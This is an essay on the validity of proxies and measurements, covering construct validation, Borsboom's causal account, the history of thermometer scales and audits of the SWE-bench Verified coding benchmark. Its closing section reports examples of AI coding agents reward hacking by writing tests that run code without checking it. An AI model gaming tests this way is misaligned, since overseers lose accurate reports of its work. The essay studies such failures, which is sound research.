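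Cronbach and Meehl wrote their paper after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that worked between 1950 and 1954 to decide what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. One established method was to correlate the test with a criterion measured at the same time or later. Another was to define a body of material, such as the words a pupil should be able to spell, and show that the questions were a fair sample of it. Both methods work only if people accept the criterion or the body of material as an adequate definition of what they want to measure. For traits such as anxiety, there was often no such definition. Anyone who tried to validate each criterion against a better one faced what Cronbach and Meehl, borrowing a phrase, called "infinite frustration".

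Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the problem with "compulsive rigidity". Suppose a psychologist thinks that patients who count the dots in a certain drawing tend to have this trait, and tests the idea against psychiatrists' ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated the patient as rigid. Asked why, the psychiatrist admits that the patient was generally easygoing but had leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots looks like equally good evidence of rigidity as straightening a blotter. If the ratings and the dot counting disagree, there is no reason to assume that the dot counting is wrong, and if they agree, we can conclude only that they reflect something in common.

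Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation as an alternative, which replaces the single comparison with many predictions. A theory of anxiety connects anxiety to other traits and to things researchers can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called such a system of connections a "nomological network". Claiming that a test measures anxiety places the test in this network, which then predicts how its scores should relate to everything else in it.

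In their invented example, test X has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If we only want to predict sweating, this correlation is all we need. But if we conclude that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at this news.

The two explanations make different predictions, so data can distinguish between them. Suppose X correlates at 0.45 with how tense students seem to their fraternity brothers, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders also score higher on X than psychopathic patients do. X barely correlates with students' career aims, values or social class, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Any one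 of these measures could be misleading, and none of them is the criterion. The case for X depends on whether a theory of anxiety accounts for the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations.

We can also use imperfect measures to set limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the trait we want to measure. If we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least $0.40^2$, or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a puzzle that requires some creativity, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively estimate that at least 36 percent of the variation does reflect creativity. The share that reflects creativity would then lie between 36 and 84 percent. The lower limit is weaker because the test and the puzzle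 might both depend on some irrelevant ability.

A weakness of the method is that a failed prediction doesn't show what went wrong. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be false, or the experiment may have been flawed. A developer who is fond of a test can always blame the theory, much as a defender of the range thesis can always add another detail to the state. Cronbach and Meehl saw this danger, so they let researchers revise the theory but required them to test the revision on fresh data, and told users to avoid a test as long as the evidence against it stood.

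A network also helps people apply a test in new situations. A counselor may have to forecast how somebody will react in circumstances where no one has tried the test, so no correlation is available. A well-supported theory of anxiety gives some basis for the forecast. In terms of the range thesis, the theory supplies the further assumptions needed to rely on a proxy outside its checked range.

### What evidence would expose each fault

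Sampling more states exposes a range error if the criterion is good. The engineer who tested the wind gauge up to 60 kilometres per hour could have found its fault by testing it at 120 with the same reference instrument. Exposing a construct error requires a better criterion or a better account of the goal, and may not require any new states. In the example with five schools, the ministry could test pupils at the same schools in September and again in June, and use the gain as its criterion. This would exclude what pupils had learned at home before the year began, but not what they learned at home during the year.

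Some experiments combine new states with a separate criterion. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a suggestion by the psychologist Harold Gulliksen that researchers coach people for a mental test and see what changes. The test still looks valid if coaching improves both their scores and their schoolwork, but it is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if only their scores improve. The coached pupils are the new states, and the researcher needs their schoolwork, as a criterion separate from the test, to interpret the result.

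### A benchmark with both faults

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models, had one fault of each kind. Each problem in the original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, comes from an issue (a reported bug or request) that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch, or change to the code. It doesn't see the tests that decide whether it succeeded. Some tests check the new behavior, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

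OpenAI knew that some of the original problems were unfair. In 2024 it had experts review 1,699 of them, with three people looking at each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to SWE-bench's website, the reviewers had to ensure that descriptions were clear, tests were correct and problems were solvable with the information given.

SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge whether a patch resolves an issue, so a patch that works but fails the tests is counted as wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark because many of its tests failed correct patches and because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

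The first conclusion came from an audit of 138 problems, 27.6 percent of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts per problem. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 problems, or 59.4 percent of those audited. In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch might not have. In 26, the tests checked for features missing from the problem description. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

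For example, one issue was a request for program diagrams to use the type hints in the program's code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct patch that gives the function a different name fails. Another problem came from a change that resolved three issues. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

The figure of 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 had struggled with. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of all 500. Among the 362 problems the audit left out, tests that fail correct patches are probably rarer, since o3 usually passed. But tests can also be too lenient, and auditing problems that a model struggled with is a poor way to find lenient tests.

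METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined how lenient the tests were by using a different criterion, whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests, without telling them who or what had written each one. About half would not have been accepted, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among maintainers. The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had actually accepted. On the adjusted scale, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because they could not revise their patches in response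 to feedback, as a human programmer normally would.

For the second conclusion, OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark, over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. This proves that the models had been exposed to those problems, but it doesn't show how many points of a model's score came from that exposure. Better evidence of an effect on scores comes from 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them nearly impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the real project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

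### Which fault came first

The tests were faulty from the start. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of another benchmark, explains that such faults arise because programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and have no reason to make those tests fair to every other possible solution. The three people who reviewed each problem in 2024 could see the tests and descriptions but still missed many of the faults.

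Others had noticed some of the faulty problems before OpenAI's audit. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best systems at the time had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the whole benchmark was faulty, which they described as a relatively low error rate. Epoch AI, the research group that published their report, still mentions the estimate on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The label comes from Benchmark Reviews, an auditing programme that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*.

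The fault may have taken so long to attract attention because the faulty problems could account for only a smaller share of failures when scores were low. Brand and Denain report a score of 33.2 percent for GPT-4o, an older model, with one set of supporting tools. At that score a model fails 334 problems, and the 82 faulty ones can account for at most a quarter of them. The best score in early 2026 was 80.9 percent, which leaves about 95 failures, and the same 82 problems could account for up to 86 percent of those. The actual share was probably lower, since models had passed some faulty problems that they shouldn't have been able to pass. OpenAI began its investigation when the best score had risen by only six points in six months, to find out whether the models or the problems were responsible.

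More attempts alone would not have answered this question. If o3 had tried each problem another 64 times, the same tests would have graded the results, and a correct patch with the wrong function name would have failed again. Someone had to read the description and decide that the patch ought to pass. By the standard proposed above, this is a construct error, because a better criterion exposed it. New states also helped, because weak models produce few correct patches and so give reviewers few examples of correct patches that fail.

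Exposure in training is closer to a range error. Solving a problem is some evidence of programming ability if the model has never seen it, but may reflect memory if the model has seen the answer. The remedy is to sample different states, for example by testing the same model on problems written after its training ended. This fault may also have existed to some degree from the start, since all the code was public and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain already rated the risk as high in 2025.

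The two faults also made each other worse. An unfair test is nearly impossible to pass by working from the description, but much easier for a model that remembers the original fix. Scores on such problems therefore depend more on memory than on programming skill, and newer models can score higher by remembering more.

OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. One review, in which AI agents did most of the checking and a researcher made the final decision, judged 200 of its 731 public problems broken. A parallel review, with five engineers per problem, found 249. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15 to 24 percent of the problems unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names that the original programmers chose.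 All three audits found a serious fault in the benchmark, but their different counts show that "broken" also needs a definition.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a ranking of coding models without an audit trail. The audit trail would include checks for leaked answers, which help find the range error, and a list of requirements that the tests assume but the descriptions omit, which helps find the construct error.

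### A range error one level up

A defender of the range thesis can reply that a construct error is a range error about the criterion. The long examination in the table is a bad guide to schools whose pupils come from different kinds of homes, but it correctly puts E ahead of D, where pupils learned the same amount at home as those at E. So the examination agrees with the goal for comparisons between schools with similar pupils, and the ministry used it outside that range. The tests in SWE-bench Verified likewise classify many patches correctly but reject correct patches that use a different function name.

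This reply often leads to a useful repair, such as comparing only schools with similar pupils. It is less convincing when a criterion has no useful range of agreement. In the earlier example where learning equals $10 - x$, the score ranks every pair of classes backwards. If the ministry used that score as a criterion for another test, it would be outside the criterion's range only because that range contains no comparisons.

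The reply also leaves open how anyone would find the criterion's range. To learn where the examination stops agreeing with the goal, the ministry has to compare it with something else, perhaps inspectors' reports on lessons. If someone doubts those reports, they need to be checked against another criterion too. Sampling more schools improves each comparison, but it doesn't show which criterion to trust. At some point somebody has to decide what the ministry means by learning, including whether it covers what children pick up at home, because adding schools to the table can't settle that.

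Checking SWE-bench Verified also required choosing a standard. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a patch does what the description requires, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would accept it into their project. In a small side study, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit, by contrast, found 82 faulty problems. Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap, but the standards also differ, because a patch can work and still be too badly written to accept. Reviewing more patches would make both figures more precise, but it would not show which one a buyer of coding software should care about. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explicitly chooses to grade patches on whether they are fit to merge, using requirements based on a method that open-source maintainers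 helped develop.

The defender can answer that such decisions come before any question about proxies. The first premise of the range thesis takes the goal as a given function, so every remaining disagreement is between the proxy and that function over some set of states. This fairly describes cases where a proxy measures the wrong attribute or only part of the right one. But it excludes vague goals by assumption, and people often adopt a proxy before deciding what they want it to measure.

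The final judgement can, however, depend partly on data. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the first criterion for a thermometer was how hot things felt. Thermometers roughly agreed with this, but they also agreed with one another, gave nearly constant melting points for the same material, and showed simple relationships between temperature and the pressure of a gas. Physicists eventually trusted thermometers over touch, the standard first used to validate them. The data justified this only because physicists wanted a quantity that appears in general laws. Someone who wants to know whether bathwater will feel comfortable may still do better to test it by hand.

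Cronbach and Meehl give a similar example from intelligence testing. Alfred Binet's scale first gained acceptance because its results tended to match teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would look for something that had distorted the teachers' judgement or held back the child's work. This is reasonable if other evidence supports the test as a measure of the ability they want to study. But a school that only wants to predict which children will impress their teachers should conclude that the test was wrong about this child.

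## Validity as a fact about causes rather than samples

An IQ test can be good evidence of a child's ability and poor evidence of whether the child will impress a teacher. People who study testing disagree about what "valid" should apply to. In American professional standards, it applies to an interpretation of scores for a particular use. In the range thesis, it applies to a proxy together with a distribution of states. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues apply it to the test itself, and argue that the causes of its scores determine whether it is valid. If they are right, a proxy can be valid without reference to any distribution, and the third premise of the range thesis is false.

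### Validity of an interpretation

The current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, and they call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in suitable courses doesn't justify using it to evaluate their teachers. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, gives the example of 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. An instructor who uses the scores to judge achievement in one course may need only fairly simple evidence, such as comparing the questions with the course's aims. More ambitious interpretations of the same scores need much stronger evidence.

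This resembles the range thesis, but a new interpretation changes the goal $V$, while a new range changes the distribution $D$. One set of scores from one group of pupils may support only one of the interpretations "these pupils are ready for algebra" and "these pupils have good teachers", although the states are the same. The airport's wind gauge, by contrast, is right at 60 kilometres per hour and wrong at 120, although the interpretation ("the wind is blowing at this speed") and the use are the same at both speeds. In practice, the interpretation and the range often change together because a new use tends to bring in new people, so somebody who follows the Standards carefully will often check a new range as well.

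The Standards also make validity depend on evidence. Samuel Messick, whose work they largely follow, defined validity in 1989 as an "integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores. Taken literally, this means a test becomes more valid as favorable studies accumulate, and a test nobody has studied has no validity yet. That is close to the strong form of the range thesis, that there is no fact about a proxy's validity beyond what somebody has checked. Borsboom, Cramer and Kievit argue that treating validity as the strength of the evidence has absurd consequences.

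Many researchers use the phrase that the Standards reject. Kim and Baghestani (2025), in *How Many Language Testing Publications Use “the Unqualified Phrase ‘the Validity of the Test’”?*, searched two language-testing journals from 2011 to 2022. Of the 449 research articles that mentioned validity, 119 (26.5 percent) referred to the validity of a test. Thirty-two of those 119 also discussed validity in terms of interpretation and use, so their authors probably knew the recommended wording. Kim and Baghestani suggest that some authors use the phrase to save words, some out of habit, and some because they follow older or rival theories of validity.

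The count is only a rough guide to how many researchers think of validity as a property of tests. It leaves out "test validity" and "valid test", which express the same idea, but includes phrases such as "predictive validity of the test", which are at least partly qualified. The count also doesn't show whether the phrase is correct.

### Validity of the test itself

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. The definition doesn't refer to any sample, correlation or population. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of air temperature because air temperature exists and warmer air makes the mercury expand.

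Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, defends this view at greater length. Much of the argument depends on separating validity, which is a property a test has or lacks, from validation, which is what researchers do to find out whether a test has it. Truth and verification differ in the same way. A test can be valid before anybody has studied it, just as there were truths about the far side of the Moon before any spacecraft photographed it. On this view, the range of states checked is part of validation, so it affects how confident we should be that a test is valid, but not whether it is.

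Borsboom invented a "number test" to show that a valid interpretation is not the same as a valid test. The test's only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. Borsboom interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence for this interpretation is excellent, but the test is plainly not valid for anything. A defender of the Standards could reply that they are meant to cover only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". Borsboom answers that calling such an interpretation valid adds nothing to calling it true, and that it is true because of a fact about the test.

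In *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, Hood (2009) thinks the two approaches may be complementary. Borsboom and colleagues explain what a claim of validity is about, and Messick supplies methods for deciding whether to believe it. This seems right, and it would let researchers keep most of the Standards' practical advice, as long as they stopped calling the result of following it "validity".

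### If measuring is only correlating

Borsboom argues mainly against the idea that validity consists of correlation. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning probably correlate almost perfectly for a listener, since both depend on the discharge's strength and distance, but recording the thunder does not measure the lightning. And if every rod in a box has the same length, a metre stick measures each one correctly, although its readings do not correlate with the rods' lengths because neither varies, which is the most extreme case of range restriction.

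If agreement is defined as bounded error, the rods are no problem, because every reading is correct. Height and weight aren't much of a problem either, since a correlation of 0.80 leaves room for large errors. Thunder is harder, because if its loudness predicted the intensity of lightning in every state, the range thesis would imply that it's a valid proxy everywhere, while Borsboom would say that it doesn't measure lightning at all. But the prediction would fail if, for example, the listener wore earplugs. If the prediction held in every possible state, the dispute would be about the word "measure" and wouldn't matter to anyone relying on the proxy.

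Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh warn more generally in *Validity and Truth* (2003) that if measuring something means only correlating with it, then everything measures everything else to some extent, and "all tests must be valid". The range thesis avoids the simplest version of this problem by requiring the correlation to reach some agreed level, but it has a similar problem. If a proxy puts at least one pair of states in the right order, its correlation with the goal is exactly 1 over a distribution that contains only those two states. Nearly every proxy is therefore perfectly valid over some distribution, so calling a proxy valid means very little unless we name the distribution and have a reason to care about it.

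The 2003 paper also concludes that the meaning of validity is partly indeterminate. It takes a test to be valid for an attribute if its scores measure that attribute, then examines whether IQ scores measure intelligence under three theories of measurement.

In fundamental measurement theory, measuring people means giving them numbers that preserve the observable relations between them. IQ scores don't do this, because two people with different patterns of right and wrong answers can get the same total, so on this theory IQ tests measure nothing. In classical test theory, a person's "true score" is the average score they would get over many imaginary repetitions of the test. If we equate intelligence with the true score, every IQ test measures intelligence by definition. Latent variable theory assumes that an unobserved variable lies behind the answers. In its simplest version, a test measures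 that variable only if expected scores rise with it and, among people with the same value of it, don't vary systematically with anything else. Research can show that a test fails this condition. Neither logic nor data settles which theory to use, so the paper concluded that the choice is partly a matter of convention.

Borsboom soon withdrew this conclusion in the preface to his dissertation, and one chapter argues that the theories converge once we repair their weaknesses. For example, if fundamental measurement theory allowed for random error and required a causal connection instead of full experimental control, it would closely resemble latent variable theory. The repaired theories share the assumption that a real attribute causes differences in scores. But someone who rejects the repairs can still say that IQ tests measure nothing, so the argument gives a reason to prefer the causal definition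 without showing that the alternatives are incoherent.

The causal definition also has little to offer on some of the proxies people argue about most. As Hood points out, psychological tests can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true, which roughly means that some of the unobservable things in our theories exist. Many goals are not things of that kind. Researchers calculate socioeconomic status, for example, by combining such things as salary, education and neighborhood. Borsboom says that they construct this quantity and do not measure it, so the question of validity doesn't arise. The same would be true of school quality if a ministry defined it as a weighted sum of several results, and perhaps of welfare under some definitions.

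Where the definition does apply, it is very permissive. In the example of five schools whose marks combined what pupils learned at school with what they learned at home, the short test had zero correlation with learning at school. But if any of those schools had taught its pupils more, its marks would have risen, so the test is valid for learning at school by the causal definition. Borsboom accepts results like this because other causes may also affect the scores, and treats how well a test measures an attribute as a separate question. The ministry cares about that separate question, because a test that meets Borsboom and colleagues' definition could still be no better than a lottery for choosing among these schools.

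### A thermometer and an ice cream kiosk

Causes still matter to the ministry because they affect what will happen in states it hasn't checked. Suppose that every day for one summer, a seaside town records the noon reading of a thermometer in the shade and the number of ice creams sold by a beach kiosk, which sells 20 for every degree above 10°C. A clerk converts sales into a temperature by dividing by 20 and adding 10. Temperatures that summer range from 15°C to 30°C, and both methods are always within half a degree of the truth, with equally large errors.

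Over that summer, the two proxies have the same correlation with temperature, the same largest error, the same share of pairs in the right order and the same value for picking out hot days. A larger sample of similar days would not distinguish them. The causal definition does not distinguish them either. Hot weather causes people to buy ice cream, so ice cream sales are a valid measure of air temperature if we take the definition literally.

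The important difference is how temperature affects each record. In the thermometer, warm air heats a liquid in a sealed tube and the liquid expands. At the kiosk, warm air makes people want ice cream, but they buy it only if they are at the beach, accept the price and find the kiosk open. These conditions happened to stay the same all summer. Anyone who knows this can predict what will happen when one of them changes.

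| Situation | Air temperature (°C) | Thermometer (°C) | Inferred from sales (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summer day | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Higher price halves sales | 25 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Festival doubles the crowd | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Kiosk closes for the winter | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Somebody moves the thermometer into the sun | 25 | 35 | 25 |

In four of these five situations the air temperature is 25°C, well within the summer record's range. The price never changed during the summer, so a defender of the range thesis can rightly say that the days with a higher price were outside the checked range. But the town's mayor never changed during the summer either, and nobody thinks the thermometer needs checking again after an election. Every later day differs from the recorded ones, if only in its date, so if every difference put a day outside the checked range, we could infer nothing from the record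 about any future day. To decide which differences matter, we need to know something about how temperature produces each number, and we can't learn that from two records that agree this closely.

### Causes that hold only over a range

A defender of the range thesis can reasonably reply that causal relationships also have limited ranges. The philosopher James Woodward builds his account of explanation on this point. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he calls a relationship invariant if it stays the same under certain changes, even if not under all. Invariance is therefore relative to a set of interventions, where an intervention changes one thing without affecting the outcome by some other route. For example, the relationship between temperature and the height of the column in a mercury thermometer holds if we heat the surrounding air from 15°C to 30°C, but not if we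 heat it until the mercury boils or the glass melts.

A proxy's validity also depends on background conditions. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a hypothetical, deeply racist society where people with dark skin are illiterate because others deny them an education. Skin color makes a difference to literacy there only because of how people behave, and it would make no difference in a society that educated everyone. The dependence of the kiosk's sales on temperature is similarly fragile. The thermometer also depends on background conditions, but on fewer of them, and most are easier to keep constant.

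If this is right, the thermometer's advantage over the kiosk is that it agrees with its goal over a wider range of states. A defender of the range thesis can accept everything in the table and still hold that calling a proxy valid means saying it agrees with its goal over some distribution. The causes explain why the thermometer agrees over more distributions than the kiosk.

People can also understand a cause fairly well and still be wrong about the range of conditions in which it works as they expect. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book, describes a reading of −120°F (−84°C) that Johann Gmelin took from a mercury thermometer in Siberia sometime between 1733 and 1743. Gmelin trusted the reading because he thought the thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be deceived. But the mercury had frozen, and the reading was far too low. He was relying on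 a real mechanism, the contraction of mercury in the cold, in conditions where it no longer worked as he supposed. In the winter of 1759–60, Joseph Adam Braun observed frozen mercury in St. Petersburg after cooling it in a mixture of nitric acid and snow.

Gmelin's mistake supports the weak form of the range thesis, in which a check guarantees nothing outside its range without further assumptions. But it is hard to reconcile with the strong form, in which there are no facts about a thermometer beyond what somebody has checked. Gmelin's readings in Siberia were wrong before Braun or anyone else had shown why. If the strong form were true, Braun would have had nothing to discover about them.

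### New operations and new concepts

A more radical reply is that the goal has no meaning outside the range where we know how to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to this view because his experiments reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before, and every existing pressure gauge broke down. He had to develop a series of new measures as he broke his own records, according to Chang's *Operationalism* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

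In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations", so each way of measuring something defines its own concept. We measure a football pitch with a tape and the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light. For Bridgman, these were strictly two concepts of length. Scientists could use one word for both if the methods agreed within experimental error wherever both worked, but only for practical reasons.

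If Bridgman was right, a ministry that replaced its test would have changed its goal as well as its proxy. The range thesis would also lose its first premise, because there would be no single $V$ with a value in every state. But the philosopher Donald Gillies objected that if a measurement method defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is. On Bridgman's view, Gmelin's reading of −120°F would be correct, because the temperature would be whatever a mercury thermometer showed. Bridgman could reply that the operation requires liquid mercury, but the obvious reason for adding this condition is that frozen mercury gives the wrong temperature.

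The philosopher Carl Hempel had a different objection, that Bridgman's rule would break science into endless separate concepts of length, temperature and everything else. Bridgman later admitted that his statement about meaning went too far when taken out of context. Chang thinks Bridgman's work is still useful as a warning against carrying a concept into new conditions without checking that any of the old connections hold there. The history of the thermometer contains good and bad examples of extending a concept in this way.

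### How temperature got beyond the thermometer

Scientists had no guarantee that their thermometers agreed even at ordinary temperatures. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, both marked at the freezing and boiling points of water, can still disagree in between. The problem was worse below mercury's freezing point and above its boiling point, where the mercury thermometer, the most trusted instrument, didn't work at all.

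At Fort Albany in 1781–82, Thomas Hutchins found a way to use a mercury thermometer down to its lower limit, the freezing point of mercury. He placed the thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled them together. The mercury in the cylinder froze first, so he could read its freezing point while the mercury in the thermometer was still liquid. The result was −40°F (−40°C). Its accuracy depended on mercury contracting evenly down to its freezing point, which a mercury thermometer can't test.

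In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared thermometers that worked in different ways. One was a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the current produced when the junction of two metals is hotter or colder than the rest of the circuit. Pouillet first showed that it agreed with an air thermometer in a very cold paste made with dry ice, then used it to find that mercury freezes at −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. The modern value is about −38.8°C. Air, alcohol and electric currents respond to cold for different reasons, so if the assumptions behind one instrument had been wrong, its readings would probably have disagreed with the others.

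High temperatures were harder to measure. Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which would boil the mercury in a thermometer and melt its glass. He knew that clay shrinks in great heat and doesn't expand again when it cools. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) describes the instrument he based on this. An unheated piece of clay fitted the widest part of a tapering brass gauge, marked zero. A piece that had been in the kiln slid further along, and Wedgwood read the temperature from the scale where it stopped. He assumed that, above red heat, the clay shrank in proportion to the temperature.

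At first this scale had no connection to any other, since it began above the boiling point of mercury. When people asked what its degrees meant in ordinary terms, Wedgwood used the expansion of a piece of silver as a link. Silver's lower range overlapped with the mercury thermometer's, and its upper range overlapped with the clay's. He concluded that red heat was about 1,077°F and that each of his degrees was worth 130 of Fahrenheit's:

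$$F = 1{,}077 + 130\,W.$$

The hottest air furnace, at 160 degrees on the clay scale, was therefore at 21,877°F.

Wedgwood had in effect met Bridgman's condition for keeping the word "temperature", because neighboring methods agreed where they overlapped. But the overlap between silver and clay covered only a small part of the clay scale, and the rest depended on a straight-line extrapolation that nobody had checked. The table compares some of the resulting melting points with those from other early methods. It also includes a revised conversion that used a lower temperature for red heat and fewer Fahrenheit degrees for each of Wedgwood's.

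| Melting point of | Wedgwood (°F) | Revised conversion (°F) | Other early methods (°F) | Modern value (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4,717 | 1,893 | 1,000 to 2,233 | about 1,762 |
| Copper | 4,587 | 2,205 | 1,450 to 2,548 | about 1,984 |
| Gold | 5,237 | 2,518 | 1,301 to 2,590 | about 1,947 |
| Cast iron | 17,977 | 8,696 | 1,601 to 3,479 | 2,100 to 2,190 |

The revised conversion gives reasonable figures for silver and copper but is still about four times too high for cast iron. No single straight line could translate Wedgwood's scale into Fahrenheit's, and someone who checked the revised conversion only against silver and copper would not have discovered this.

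The chemist John Frederic Daniell had good reasons to reject Wedgwood's figures even without a reliable thermometer for such temperatures. Every chemist who used silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat. Wedgwood's figures put its melting point more than four times higher than red heat, but the small amount of extra fuel and air needed to melt the silver couldn't produce such a rise. Daniell also pointed out that iron begins to melt when smiths weld it, so cast iron couldn't plausibly need another 5,000 degrees to melt.

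Chang uses this argument to explain why people thought kilns had a temperature in the ordinary sense at all. People believed that a steady fire heats things steadily, that more fuel produces more heat, and that when a hot object touches a cold one their temperatures move closer together. These rough causal beliefs applied in the kiln as well as the kitchen, and they gave "temperature" a meaning at high heat before anyone could measure it there. A new scale had to fit that meaning, a requirement Chang calls conformity. A second requirement, overlap, is that old and new methods agree where both work. Wedgwood's scale met overlap at least roughly, but Daniell showed that its results conflicted with what people already knew about fire.

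The rival methods had weaknesses too. Some scientists measured the expansion of platinum and assumed it expanded evenly with temperature. Others put a hot object in ice and measured how much ice melted, assuming the object gave up the same amount of heat for every degree it cooled. Others timed how long an object took to cool, which required a law of cooling that nobody had confirmed at such temperatures. Chang judges that each of these standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

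Agreement between the methods is evidence, even though the reasoning may look circular because platinum supports the ice method and the ice method supports platinum. If the assumptions had all been badly wrong, there would be little reason for the methods to give similar temperatures. For the same reason, several different predictions supported an anxiety test better than any one of them could in Cronbach and Meehl's example. Chang accepts that agreement is a guide for improving concepts and measurements, not a strict proof. The figures for each metal differed by a factor of about two, so the agreement was too loose to establish the melting point of gold. But it was good enough to reject a scale that put cast iron at more than five times the highest rival figure.

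### What knowledge of causes can justify

Daniell's argument is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the range thesis. He reached a correct conclusion about temperatures that nobody could yet measure well, using causal knowledge gained mostly at lower temperatures. If there were no facts about a scale beyond the range where somebody had checked it, Daniell could not have been right about Wedgwood's scale.

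The weak form of the claim still holds. Every successful extension of the temperature scale needed some assumption that the earlier measurements didn't guarantee. Such assumptions can be wrong, as Wedgwood's was about clay. Knowledge of causes is often their best source, but that knowledge comes from experience in particular conditions and can fail elsewhere, as it did for Gmelin. Two methods with different mechanisms are therefore safer than one, especially if a single fault is unlikely to affect both.

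Causal knowledge is particularly useful when acting on a proxy creates new states, because nobody can sample those in advance. The ministry knows roughly what produces scores, including that teachers can raise them by drilling likely questions. So it can predict before paying a bonus that the bonus will weaken the connection between scores and learning, just as the town's clerk can predict how a higher price will affect the kiosk's record. It is harder to predict how much the connection will weaken, because that depends on how teachers respond, and the ministry understands teachers much less well than physicists understand mercury.

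## Whether construct error should stay a separate category

When a ministry discovers that its test has failed, it can survey more schools, shrink the bonus, write a new test or define learning more carefully. Which of these will help depends on what went wrong. The range thesis treats the possible faults as one, while people who study testing often discuss construct error separately. We can judge each approach by how much it would help the ministry choose among these remedies.

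### What a classification of failures is for

A useful classification separates cases that need different treatment, has a place for every case, and helps people choose a remedy.

Cases of Goodhart failure don't always fit just one of the four kinds. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, points out that Garrabrant defines the adversarial kind in terms of agents and most of the others statistically, which makes it hard to show that the kinds don't overlap and that they cover every failure. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, the adversarial kind overlaps with the others.

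*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the four kinds to AI coding agents and runs into the same difficulty. Its example of an extremal failure is an agent that has to maximize test coverage and writes tests that run the code without checking its logic. Its example of a causal failure is an agent that has to add unit tests and writes passing tests without the careful work that usually goes with them. Such tests are "a symptom of good code, not a cause of it". But both agents could write the same tests.

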